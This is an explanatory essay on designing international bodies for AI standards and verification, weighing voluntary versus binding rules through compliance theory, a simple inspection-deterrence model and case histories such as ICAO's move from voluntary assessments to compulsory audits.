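# How to design international bodies for AI standards and verification, and whether to begin with voluntary rules

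## What standards bodies and verification bodies do

International bodies for AI standards and verification write common rules for AI systems, check whether companies and governments follow them, or do both. Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for most industries, have already issued several on AI. No worldwide body, however, has the right to inspect AI developers as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants. A new organisation could publish voluntary standards. A treaty could also give it the right to inspect data centres, the buildings full of specialised computers where companies train and run AI models. Many writers want both eventually but disagree about which should come first.

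Governments disagree about whether to have such a body. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two days later, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

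### One rule, five tasks

Standards and verification involve several jobs, which different organisations can do. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), written after a workshop with specialists on aviation, nuclear power and finance, concluded that choosing which functions to perform matters more than choosing which existing institution to copy. Microsoft sells AI and would have to obey the rules, so its views on who should write them should be treated with some caution, but its advice to separate the functions is sound.

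A rule might require developers to test every model above a threshold for dangerous capabilities before release. The threshold, the point at which extra duties begin, could be a level of compute or of measured capability. Compute is the processing work used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For example, 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform about 10^26 operations in 100 days. The rule is meant for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and a compute threshold is a rough way to identify them. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and an outsider who knows the number of chips and the running time can check it. But a better training method may produce a dangerous model below the threshold. A capability threshold tracks the danger itself, but using it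 to decide which models to test is circular, because someone must test a model to learn whether it has crossed the threshold. A workable rule would probably use compute to decide who must test and capability to decide what happens next.

The first task is to write the standard. A standard is a published document that says what a product, process or organisation must do or achieve, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Our one-sentence rule lacks far too much detail to serve as a standard. Its drafters would have to specify which capabilities count (such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks), how many attempts the testers get, which tools the model may use, and what result blocks a release. An ISO committee, a national agency, a group of companies or a new international body could draft it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European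 Union* (2026) describes standards as the means of turning legal duties into engineering practice that companies carry out, assessors audit and authorities enforce. It also acknowledges that AI lacks accepted methods for many kinds of evaluation, so the drafters would have to invent some of the measurements they prescribe.

The next step is conformity assessment, which means checking by test, audit or certificate that something meets a standard. The developer, a private auditor or a government laboratory can run the tests. The developer knows the model best but also loses most from a bad result, which is why the leaders behind the September call want independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. In most industries, an official body confirms that the auditor or laboratory is competent and independent, a process called accreditation.

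A developer might report the results to the public, to its national regulator or to an international secretariat. The choice affects what it can safely disclose, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make a weapon. Reporting also covers what goes wrong after release. Following expert workshops in 2023, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen complained in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that no comprehensive international register of AI incidents existed. An international body could run one without the power to carry out on-site inspections.

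Verification, the fourth task, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state or company keeps a commitment. Verifiers need to establish whether reports are correct, such as whether the tests took place as described and whether the released model is the one that was tested. They also need to establish whether reports are complete, since a developer could train a large model without reporting it. A private auditor can check correctness if the developer gives it access, but it has no right to search for a hidden data centre. To do that, a national regulator needs legal powers and an international inspectorate needs the consent of the state.

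The IAEA faces both problems with nuclear material. It uses safeguards to check that states do not divert this material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the methods: accounting for declared material, on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. An inspection is verification on site by people or instruments. Routine inspections are scheduled, while challenge inspections take place when another party demands them on suspicion. For AI, Ho and others have suggested a range of verification from self-reporting to the detection and inspection of large data centres, according to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies.

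The last step is responding to a breach. An auditor can withdraw a certificate. A national regulator can fine the company or block the release, if its law allows. An international inspectorate can usually only report its findings, and other bodies or member states decide how to respond. The proposals in the literature review go much further. Trager and others propose that states impose trade barriers on countries whose AI oversight is not certified, and Nindler would allow the use of force under the UN Security Council's powers in extreme cases.

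### Degrees of bindingness

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) classifies international rules on three dimensions, each a matter of degree and able to vary independently. These replace the usual labels of hard law, for commitments with legal force, and soft law, for those without it, because the two labels leave out most of what a designer has to decide.

Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe was moderately precise,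 but its signatories stated explicitly that it was not legally binding.

Legal form is therefore a poor guide to how demanding a rule is. Governments could put our testing rule, word for word, into a declaration or a treaty. They could also write a treaty that binds them to very little. Abbott and colleagues cite the climate convention, under which states must act on emissions only after considering their own "priorities, objectives, and circumstances". A duty to test AI models "with due regard to national circumstances" would be law but would permit almost anything. Escape clauses also weaken obligations. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and a government that feared losing an AI race might well decide that they had.

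Precision matters most where states delegate little authority. Domestic law can use a vague phrase like "due care" because courts give it meaning over time. Few international regimes have such courts, so the actors a vague norm governs mostly interpret it themselves. A rule to "test adequately for dangerous capabilities" would leave the developer or its government to decide what is adequate, unless an independent body had that job. States can also use precise wording to keep a body weak. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision, a sign of high legalization, may indicate low delegation. At the 1998 conference on the international criminal court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each offence to avoid a broad grant of authority. A state wary of AI inspectors could likewise press for an exact list of tests to limit their authority.

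Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves it. Anyone designing a verification body needs two more dimensions. The first is how intrusive the checking is, which ranges from a signed self-declaration, through an audit of documents, to on-site inspections at short notice. Delegation only partly captures this, because a tribunal with wide authority to interpret a treaty may never inspect a site, and inspectors who can enter a site may have no authority to rule on what they find. The second is what a violator stands to lose, whether reputation, customers, market access or security.

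The table places three bodies on all five dimensions. One of them, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), sets rules against money laundering and relies on peer review, in which states examine another state's conduct. Abbott and colleagues class technical standards as low in obligation, high in precision and low in delegation. The other placements are judgements, and a specialist might place some of them one step higher or lower.

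| | ISO standards | FATF recommendations | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Low in law, strong in politics | High: states accept safeguards by treaty |
| Precision | High | Medium to high | High for declared nuclear material |
| Delegation | Low: ISO writes, others certify | Medium: other members assess and judge | High: a permanent staff inspects and a board judges |
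| Intrusiveness | Low: an auditor hired by the firm | Medium: assessors study laws and visit the country | High: inspectors, cameras, seals and samples |
| Cost of a breach | Loss of a certificate, perhaps of customers | Public listing, which can make banks wary of the country | A finding of non-compliance and possible referral to the Security Council |

FATF's recommendations are voluntary but not weak, since a country that ignores them can face consequences even though no treaty backs them. The IAEA column makes the agency look slightly stronger than it is, because the last row lists consequences that may follow but don't reliably do so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that enforcement remains hard in times of geopolitical tension.

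Existing AI documents also differ along these dimensions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating a US government risk framework, UNESCO and OECD recommendations, and ISO's AI standards as interchangeable binding rules, since they differ in status and function. A document's status can also change while its text stays the same. For example, a company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that following this standard creates no legal presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, because the EU must first cite a standard in its Official Journal. Such a citation would make a voluntary standard the easiest route to legal compliance.

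Recent pledges are weakest on the consequences of breaking them. Six governments and ten AI companies back the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French presidency issued in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but that the means of enforcement remain unclear. CeSIA, a French safety group, says the pledge lacks effective enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Still, a voluntary pledge can be more intrusive than a binding law, since the pledge may include independent testing while the law might require only self-reporting.

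### Binding states and binding companies

A treaty binds states, but private companies build most frontier models. A treaty containing our testing rule would reach those companies only once each member state passed a law, appointed a regulator and enforced the rule. A treaty body can then assess the state, the company or both. The IAEA inspects individual facilities, but it is governments that have the duty to accept its safeguards. FATF mostly assesses whether countries supervise their banks properly, rather than checking the banks itself.

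Trager and others apply the FATF idea to AI through jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies a state's oversight of AI companies rather than the companies themselves. They argue that this would better protect industrial secrets, because domestic regulators rather than foreigners would inspect the companies closely. But other states would then have to trust the domestic regulator as well as the international body. A lenient regulator with good paperwork might pass, so the international body would need some way to check more than the paperwork.

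At the other end, Chowdhury, also in *International AI Institutions*, proposes a global body whose independent decisions AI companies must obey, with power to require changes to a generative model or halt its use. The body would deal with companies directly instead of through national governments. But governments would have to give it authority that they seldom give to anyone, and a company could resist an order unless a state was willing to enforce it. Contracts can partly avoid these problems. A cloud provider, insurer or large customer can require a certificate from a developer in any country without a treaty, but it can also drop the requirement whenever it chooses.

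### Four possible orders

Sequencing is the order in which a regime acquires members, rules, inspection rights and penalties. The proposals for AI fall roughly into four such orders, and the five dimensions help identify what each would postpone.

Under a voluntary-first approach, standards, shared research and incident reporting begin at once, and legal duties may follow. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an international AI organisation that would, at least initially, have little institutional formality and use soft law to help national policymakers. Wallach and colleagues divide their design into five components and argue that only one, a body with limited enforcement powers, needs a treaty. They would prefer a treaty overall, but argue that the other four components should not wait for it. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which began without legal force and was later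 built on by binding covenants. This example shows that voluntary rules can lead to binding ones, but not how often they do or how long it takes.

If binding rules came first, states would agree on legal duties and inspection before relying on pledges. At the Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for binding international frameworks in place of corporate self-regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Under binding rules, no developer would have to slow down on the strength of a promise that its rivals might break. Getting states to consent would be difficult, given the American position at the same meeting. AI may also change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

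A third route starts with a club, a small group of states that accepts strict rules first and admits others later. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD official, argues that governments can create a focused body quickly when they want to, and cites the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and FATF in 1989. The article's argument is about speed, but both bodies also began with a limited membership. The literature review leaves open whether an informal club would be enough at first. It records the view that broad forums tend towards the lowest common denominator, while others reply that a regime without China could end up fractured and ineffective. A club missing either of the two leading AI powers would leave a large share of frontier AI development outside its rules.

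With parallel tracks, several of these efforts would start together. Standards committees would write test methods while national regulators imposed duties under their own laws, engineers tried out verification tools and diplomats negotiated. The September call roughly follows this approach, with separate requests to companies, governments and UN members. Microsoft's scheme of industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance is similar, but the other two layers build on the standards, so standards would come slightly earlier. The risk is that the tracks become inconsistent with one another. There is already a small example in Europe, where *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no published mapping between the international AI standards and those being prepared for the EU's AI Act. A company that has to satisfy both must therefore work out for itself how they correspond, with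 no authority to confirm the result.

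## What theory says about starting with voluntary rules

Scholars of international law and politics have debated whether to begin with voluntary rules since at least the early 1990s, mostly in relation to trade, arms control and the environment. Much of the debate depends on why states break their promises. Clear standards, advice and regular reporting may be enough if states usually do so by accident or because they lack the means to comply. But if they usually do so because they gain from cheating, a voluntary start will work only for rules that states can follow with little sacrifice.

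### Cheaper to agree, easier to change

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the best-known case for soft law in 2000. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) sets it out alongside related arguments by other scholars. Abbott and Snidal saw advantages in hard law too. They argued that states tend to choose it when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating is both likely and harmful. A binding promise is easier to believe because a state that breaks it faces heavier sanctions or more damage to its reputation. If a parliament turns the treaty into domestic law, citizens can also use it against their own government.

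These advantages come with drawbacks that states face early. Governments bargain long and hard over a text when they expect others to hold them to it. They also give up some freedom to decide sensitive matters for themselves, which the literature calls a sovereignty cost. Abbott and Snidal expect states to turn to softer forms when agreement becomes harder to reach, because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home is difficult, the subject is politically charged or the gains fall unevenly.

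Theory does not settle whether rules for frontier AI should begin as hard or soft law. The stakes and the temptation to cheat are high, which favours hard law, but the facts are uncertain and the gains are uneven, which favours soft law.

Uncertainty is probably the best reason to start with voluntary rules for AI. If a treaty fixed a compute threshold and better training methods made it obsolete, the parties would have to negotiate and ratify an amendment, whereas a committee could change a voluntary guideline at its next meeting. Treaty drafters can reduce this problem by putting thresholds in an annex that a technical body may revise, but then states must trust that body with real authority, which is one of the things they find hard to agree on.

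A voluntary period can also produce information. By trying out a rule that developers must test models before release, states could learn how long the tests take, how often two laboratories disagree and which results predict harm. Wallach and colleagues see soft law as a way for states to test commitments before making them formal. David Trubek and his co-authors, whom Shaffer and Pollack discuss, expect a larger effect. They argue that peer review and the exchange of good practice can build trust and shared ideas, so that non-binding standards become binding rules once uncertainty falls. On this view, states may also come to want different things.

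Companies can join a voluntary scheme directly, whereas only states can be party to a treaty. Chatham House's *Influence of soft law grows in international governance* (2021) lists this as an advantage of soft law, along with decisions that take less effort to reach. Company participation matters more for AI than for most subjects because a few companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge.

Abbott and Snidal describe three routes from a modest beginning to a stronger regime. States can sign a binding framework with little detail and add more later. A few states can make an agreement that others join, or states can adopt a non-binding instrument that later leads to binding commitments. Abbott and Snidal add that states can combine these routes, and that soft law is often "preferable on its own terms" rather than as a stage toward harder law.

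The argument from uncertainty can also delay that harder stage, because it remains a reason to wait for as long as the uncertainty lasts. With AI that could be a long time, since each generation of models may raise new questions.

### Accident or design

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes doubted for a different reason that a regime needs penalties. In a 1993 article and related work, they argued that states mostly keep their treaties and that most breaches are not deliberate. They attributed non-compliance to vague wording, states' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and social or economic changes beyond a government's control. Their critics call this the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage together.

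Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, describe the managerialist view fairly before attacking it. Managerialists want better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help for states that fall short, and more transparency about what each party is doing. They regard punishment as expensive, political and badly aimed. For example, if states retaliate against a polluter by polluting too, they hurt every state that kept the agreement and may not hurt the violator enough to change its conduct. Managerialists also argue that sanctions look illegitimate because they work best against weak countries.

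Countries could breach an AI rule in good faith. Two regulators might interpret "dangerous capability" differently, or a small country might have nobody able to run the tests. A clearer definition or access to a shared laboratory would help more than a fine.

People sometimes cite the managerial view in favour of voluntary rules, but it doesn't support leaving out verification. Chayes and Chayes thought transparency especially important, partly because a state considering cheating expects to gain less if others are likely to find out. They would therefore want reporting and perhaps inspection early on, with punishment left out or kept in the background.

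A later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998), questions whether the innocent causes are really innocent. Negotiators often write vague clauses on purpose because they cannot agree on clear ones but still want a treaty. The parties should be able to clear up accidental vagueness quickly once a dispute exposes it. Capacity is also partly a choice. A government that wants its AI companies to move fast can create the regulator a treaty requires but give it too few staff to check anything. Sending money to every state that falls short may even encourage others to fall short.

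Violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the two world wars, are hard to blame on confusion. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and that one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. More transparency would have helped with the violations it missed, but would not have created the political will to respond.

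### Easy promises and deep ones

Downs and colleagues' main objection is that high compliance without enforcement may mean that states keep their word, or only that they promised what they meant to do anyway. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras in two districts make equally few mistakes, although one district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

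Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is hard to measure because we can only guess what they would have done, but the concept still helps us interpret compliance. If a company already publishes a safety policy and then pledges to publish one, we would learn almost nothing from its perfect compliance about whether it would delay a profitable model.

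They illustrate the link to enforcement with a model of two states that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. Each benefits if both cut their tariffs, but does better still by keeping its own high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but deeper agreements need larger penalties across problems of this kind.

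A penalty here means anything that offsets the gain from cheating, such as the loss of a promised loan, exclusion from another agreement or retaliation by a trading partner. A regime may therefore have more enforcement than its text suggests. Downs points out that a successful deterrent never has to be used, so when states seldom impose penalties, enforcement could be either working or irrelevant.

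History gives the argument fair support. SALT II, a Soviet-American arms agreement, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so compliance required little restraint. In trade, states deepened cooperation and strengthened enforcement in the same negotiation, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Before then, a state that lost a dispute could veto the panel's report. The WTO rules made adoption automatic unless every member objected.

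START, a later agreement, is an awkward case for this theory because it cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so earlier Soviet conduct is no longer evidence of what would have happened without a treaty. They may be right, but a theory becomes hard to test if its defenders can discount each deep treaty that lacks penalties.

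Downs and two colleagues also scored 50 environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between the strength of enforcement and the change in behaviour since signature, their measure of depth. Downs calls that measure crude, and only ten of the agreements specified sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The correlation could arise because penalties changed behaviour, or because states that already intended to act were also willing to accept penalties. In either case, it is evidence against the claim that enforcement and depth are unrelated.

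However, some rules need no enforcement because they solve coordination problems, in which each party does best by doing what the others do. Downs's examples are rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notifying others of a nuclear accident. A common format for AI incident reports is probably similar, since a state gains little by using a different one (though it may gain by not reporting at all). Downs suggests that young organisations tend to begin with such rules because members mistrust each other most at that stage. A new AI body could therefore see ten years of excellent compliance with shared formats and test methods and still know little about whether its members would obey a rule that made them stop a training run.

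### What defenders of soft law can reply

Some defenders of soft law reverse the depth argument. They say states may promise more when they do not fear punishment, so a voluntary text can be more ambitious than a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack report this claim, along with a distinction by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that makes it more plausible. Compliance means that behaviour matches a rule, while effectiveness means that the rule changed the behaviour. If a voluntary code sets a target of a 50 per cent cut and states achieve 30, while a treaty requires 10 and states achieve 10, the code has the worse compliance record and may have done more good. But the 30 per cent counts only if the code caused it, and Downs and colleagues would ask what cuts the states were already planning.

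Weak penalties can also be deliberate. Downs argues that penalties were weak under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, because governments were uncertain about their own future. They wanted free trade most of the time but expected that they might need to protect an industry in a severe recession. So they agreed on penalties large enough to discourage frequent cheating but small enough that a government could still break the rules when it needed to. An AI agreement might need similarly weak penalties to attract any signatures, although this leniency is more dangerous if states would use it exactly when they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

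Some theorists, whom Downs calls transformationalists, go further and think that enforcement does harm. They argue that the threat of sanctions keeps states from joining and makes those that do join treat each other as adversaries, when discussion inside a broad regime might have led them to deeper commitments. Downs replies that outside changes, such as a shift in relative prices, explain more of the progress in regimes than discussion does, and that data from 21 environmental agreements cast doubt on the idea that commitments deepen steadily. If that is right, cheaper testing would be more likely to strengthen a voluntary AI body than growing trust among its members would.

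Shaffer and Pollack raise a problem for both camps. Much of this theory rests on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. That model leaves out disputes over the terms of cooperation. Two governments may both want an international test for dangerous capabilities while each insists on the method its own companies already use. Inspectors and penalties would not settle that dispute, which could delay a voluntary standard as well as a treaty. Starting with voluntary rules therefore does not always lead to quick agreement.

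### Starting deep with a few

If deep rules need enforcement and most states will not accept it, an obvious alternative is a club of those that will. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a separate 1998 article that a club can end up with deeper rules than a regime that starts broad and weak, even after the club has admitted more members.

Starting with fewer states could lead to a stricter rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose five states of equal size are willing to cut some risky activity by 60, 50, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, and they decide by consensus. If all five negotiate at once, the least willing state can hold the rule at 10 per cent, and any later increase will also need its consent. If the three most willing states begin alone, they can agree on 40 per cent and let others join on the same terms. The other two may join once staying outside becomes worse for them than making the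 larger cut, or once their views change, and the rule stays at 40 per cent when they do.

Before anyone else joins, the club's cuts total 120 points (three times 40), compared with 50 for the broad regime. That advantage would disappear if each of the two outsiders expanded the activity by 35 per cent, perhaps because business moved there. The risk is considerable for AI, where developers might relocate or a rival state might use the time to catch up.

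A club also needs benefits it can withhold from outsiders. When members reduce a global danger, states that did nothing benefit too. Downs notes that this encourages free riding and makes violators hard to punish, and that each member's incentive to punish falls as membership grows. Access to a market, advanced chips or shared research could make membership worth having, because members can deny these to outsiders.

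The founders also write rules that suit themselves. A powerful state left out may promote different rules in another forum rather than join on terms it did not help set. Shaffer and Pollack expect this where powerful states disagree about who gains. The club argument is strongest when the outsiders are hesitant and need the members more than the members need them, and much weaker when the main outsider can build its own club.

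### When a soft start gets in the way

Chatham House also warns that soft law gives states a way to avoid legal obligations on important subjects. It lists economic competition and some security issues among the areas that need hard law. Starting with a voluntary scheme might use up the political pressure that would otherwise have produced a binding one.

This could happen with AI. After a serious incident, a government can sign a declaration within weeks and show voters that it has acted. Companies that follow a voluntary code can tell legislators that a law would duplicate it. By the time the code's weaknesses become clear, the public may have stopped paying attention.

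Voluntary rules may also build support for binding ones. A company that pays for thorough testing loses ground to competitors that do not, so it has a reason to support a law that binds everyone. Whether this effect is the stronger one probably depends on how demanding the voluntary rule is and whether outsiders can see who follows it. A rule that costs nothing to follow gives companies no such reason. If a rule is expensive to follow and the results are public, careful companies can show that their competitors gain an advantage by ignoring it. Governments could also set an expiry date for the voluntary rule, or agree in advance on what would trigger treaty negotiations. A later government could ignore such a clause, but it would have to do so openly.

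Soft law can also weaken existing binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with a treaty sometimes promote new non-binding norms elsewhere to make its requirements less clear. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified foods. A government that disliked the EU's AI Act could do the same by backing a looser international standard and then asking the EU to accept it. Once a law refers to a voluntary standard, governments begin to bargain over the standard's wording as they would over a treaty. Voluntary standards may therefore be easy to negotiate only while they have few consequences.

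### A simple model of inspection

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. Two states agree to restrain themselves, for example by not training models above a compute threshold until they have agreed on safety tests. Each earns c per period while both comply. A state that cheats earns d in each period it goes undetected. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability p in each period, after which the agreement ends and each state earns n forever. Undetected cheating pays more than compliance, and compliance pays more than collapse, so d > c > n. The weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one is δ, which lies between 0 and 1.

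Suppose that one state cheats for a single period. It gains d − c immediately. If inspectors catch it, it earns n instead of c from the next period on, and today it values that stream of losses at δ(c − n)/(1 − δ). Since they catch it with probability p, compliance pays when

p × δ(c − n)/(1 − δ) ≥ d − c

which rearranges to

p ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / (δ(c − n))

A state that cheats undetected faces the same choice in the next period. So if a state does not gain from cheating once, it does not gain from cheating repeatedly either.

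| | c | d | n | δ | Lowest p that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small temptation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Large temptation | 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Large temptation, impatient state | 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 (impossible) |

When the temptation to cheat is small, inspectors can miss a violation in almost nine periods out of ten and still deter cheating. When the reward for cheating rises to 12, they must catch half of all violations in each period. If the state is also impatient, the formula gives a required detection probability of 3, which is impossible, so even perfect inspection would fail. A government might be this impatient because it expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years, or because it thinks the agreement will soon collapse.

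In the third case, better inspection alone would not be enough. A one-off penalty imposed in the period after the violation would have to be at least 10 if detection were certain, and at least 25 if inspectors caught only half of violations. Alternatively, members could share a benefit and withdraw it from anyone they catch. That benefit would have to be worth at least 4 per period if detection were certain, and at least 10 if the chance of detection were one in two, because undetected cheats would keep it.

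The model leaves out several things that matter for AI, including false alarms, and most of them make the task harder. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach in 5 per cent of the periods without one, and each report ended the agreement, even honest states would lose it after 20 periods on average. The agreement would then be worth less, and the lowest workable p would rise from 0.11 to 0.21 in the first case and from 0.5 to about 0.78 in the second. Downs recommends requiring more evidence before imposing a penalty, and making the penalty larger. He admits that politicians who follow this advice could be accused of ignoring violations.

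States are also unequal, and the one ahead in AI may expect to do well without any agreement. If its n were 2.5 instead of 1, deterring it would require a p of 0.44, compared with 0.11 for the other state. If its n exceeded c, it would have no reason to restrain itself. So either the inspectorate has to be able to deter the state that is hardest to deter, or the agreement has to offer that state more.

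The model's most serious omission is a lead that cannot be reversed. It assumes that once a cheat is caught, the other state can restore the balance by ending the agreement. If a state could gain a permanent advantage by cheating undetected for three periods, deterrence would depend on the chance of detection within those periods. That chance is only about 30 per cent when p is 0.11, and 87.5 per cent when p is 0.5. Later detection would be of little use, because the threat of ending the agreement would no longer deter a state that had already won.

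When states decide what to build first, the size of the temptation to break a rule matters more than the legal form of the first document. States can immediately adopt rules that require them to give up little, using voluntary standards with few or no inspectors. Shared test methods and record-keeping would make later violations easier to recognise, which raises p. But voluntary standards alone do little to increase what a violator loses.

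A demanding rule needs working inspections from the first day. If a treaty limited training immediately but inspections began only three years later, p would be close to zero during the years when mistrust was greatest. Negotiators could instead begin inspections under an undemanding rule and tighten it as detection improves. But inspectors threaten commercial and military secrets even under a mild rule, and a state may decide that it would get too little in return for admitting them. Better inspection would not be enough for states as impatient as the one in the third case, and negotiators would have to settle the penalties or the shared benefits before asking for restraint.

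## Case histories from aviation, shipping, finance, ozone protection and nuclear safety

Five civil regimes provide some evidence, which theory cannot, of how often states tighten rules that began without checks or penalties and how long they take to do it. In aviation, shipping, finance and ozone protection, states later added audits, public lists or trade bans to such rules. In nuclear safety, governments tried to write a stricter rule after the Fukushima accident but adopted only a declaration with no legal force.

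### Aviation: fifty years of standards before compulsory audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for civil aviation. States signed its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, on 7 December 1944, so its rules had a legal basis from the start. But for about fifty years ICAO had no programme to check whether its members followed them.

ICAO's Council, an elected group of member states, adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. A new standard needs two-thirds of the Council's votes, but no parliament has to ratify it. The standard takes effect within three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.

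A single state can still depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO immediately if it finds the standard impracticable or wants a different rule. When the Council amends a standard, a state that leaves its own rules unchanged has 60 days to give notice, and the Council informs every other member. This comply-or-notify rule makes standards easier to adopt, because a government that dislikes one does not need to block it. A state that departs from a standard can face restrictions, though. Other states do not have to recognise its licences and certificates if its requirements fall below ICAO's minimum standards, and an aircraft whose certificate records a shortfall may enter another country only with that country's permission.

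A standard for testing AI models could work the same way. A state that let developers release models with fewer tests than the standard requires would have to tell other states, which could then decide whether to allow those models into their markets. The weakness is that this depends on honest reporting. A government whose aviation laws match the international standards might report no differences, even if it has no inspectors to enforce those laws.

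The United States was the first to send inspectors to check whether other countries met ICAO's standards, and it penalised those that failed by restricting access to its own market. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner crashed on Long Island, raising questions about how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, oversaw foreign airlines. The FAA tried out visits to 12 countries and formally established its programme in August 1992. According to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team typically spends a week with the foreign regulator and judges it, rather than its airlines, against ICAO's standards in eight areas. A country that fails in any one of them goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing US services but cannot expand them, and airlines with no US services cannot start any. Under a 1994 policy, the FAA publishes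 the results.

ICAO followed within a few years. ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* traces the effort to a 1992 resolution about states that might have difficulty supervising their airlines, while its *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* starts in 1995, when some states complained that ICAO had no way to ensure that all members met their obligations. By 1996 ICAO was running voluntary assessments, funded by voluntary contributions. It carried out 67 of them in two years, showed the results only to the state concerned, and found weak oversight across the world.

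Those results strengthened the case for compulsory audits. The heads of national aviation authorities recommended them at a meeting in Montreal in November 1997. ICAO's Assembly of all members approved them on 2 October 1998, and they began on 1 January 1999. The Assembly acted by resolution, without amending the Chicago Convention, and put the audits on the regular budget. Every government had to sign the same memorandum, without changes. FlightGlobal reported that members agreed to use the audits only for safety, so that nobody would exploit them for commercial gain. The journalist Graham Warwick wrote that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, although ICAO still could not fine a government or ground an airline.

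The order of events suggests that American pressure mattered. A government that expected a visit from the FAA had good reason to prefer an international audit that treated all countries alike. ICAO gives equal treatment as the reason for a compulsory programme, but it attributes the change to the results of the voluntary assessments. American pressure and the assessment results probably both contributed, but the dates alone don't show how much each mattered.

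ICAO then released the results in stages. From 1999 all members could read a summary of each audit. After the audits expanded in the mid-2000s, members could read the full report and the public could read a summary. In 2007 states called for a separate warning for the most serious failures, the "significant safety concern", and in 2010 the Assembly told the Council to find a way to publish these warnings. ICAO reports that states fixed problems more quickly when more of the results were disclosed, though it is judging its own programme and gives no figures. Few governments would have volunteered for an assessment in 1996 if the whole world could read the result.

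The audits are less compulsory today than their history suggests. Since 2013 ICAO has monitored its 193 members continuously and used audits as one tool among several. In ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), the Council counted 114 auditors on its roster and warned that retirements and a frozen budget threatened the programme. It also proposed a resolution urging members to accept audits "as much as practicable", which is weak wording for a duty. ICAO puts some pressure on reluctant states through a twice-yearly bulletin that lists those asking to postpone an audit. In 2025 ICAO named six countries with significant safety concerns, including Russia, and one unresolved concern dated from 2018.

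States made audits compulsory about 55 years after the treaty, but only about three years after the first voluntary assessments. That three-year transition may be hard to repeat for AI, because the assessors of 1996 had five decades of detailed standards to check against, while AI evaluators have few agreed test methods. A voluntary period for AI would have to produce the standards as well as try out the audits.

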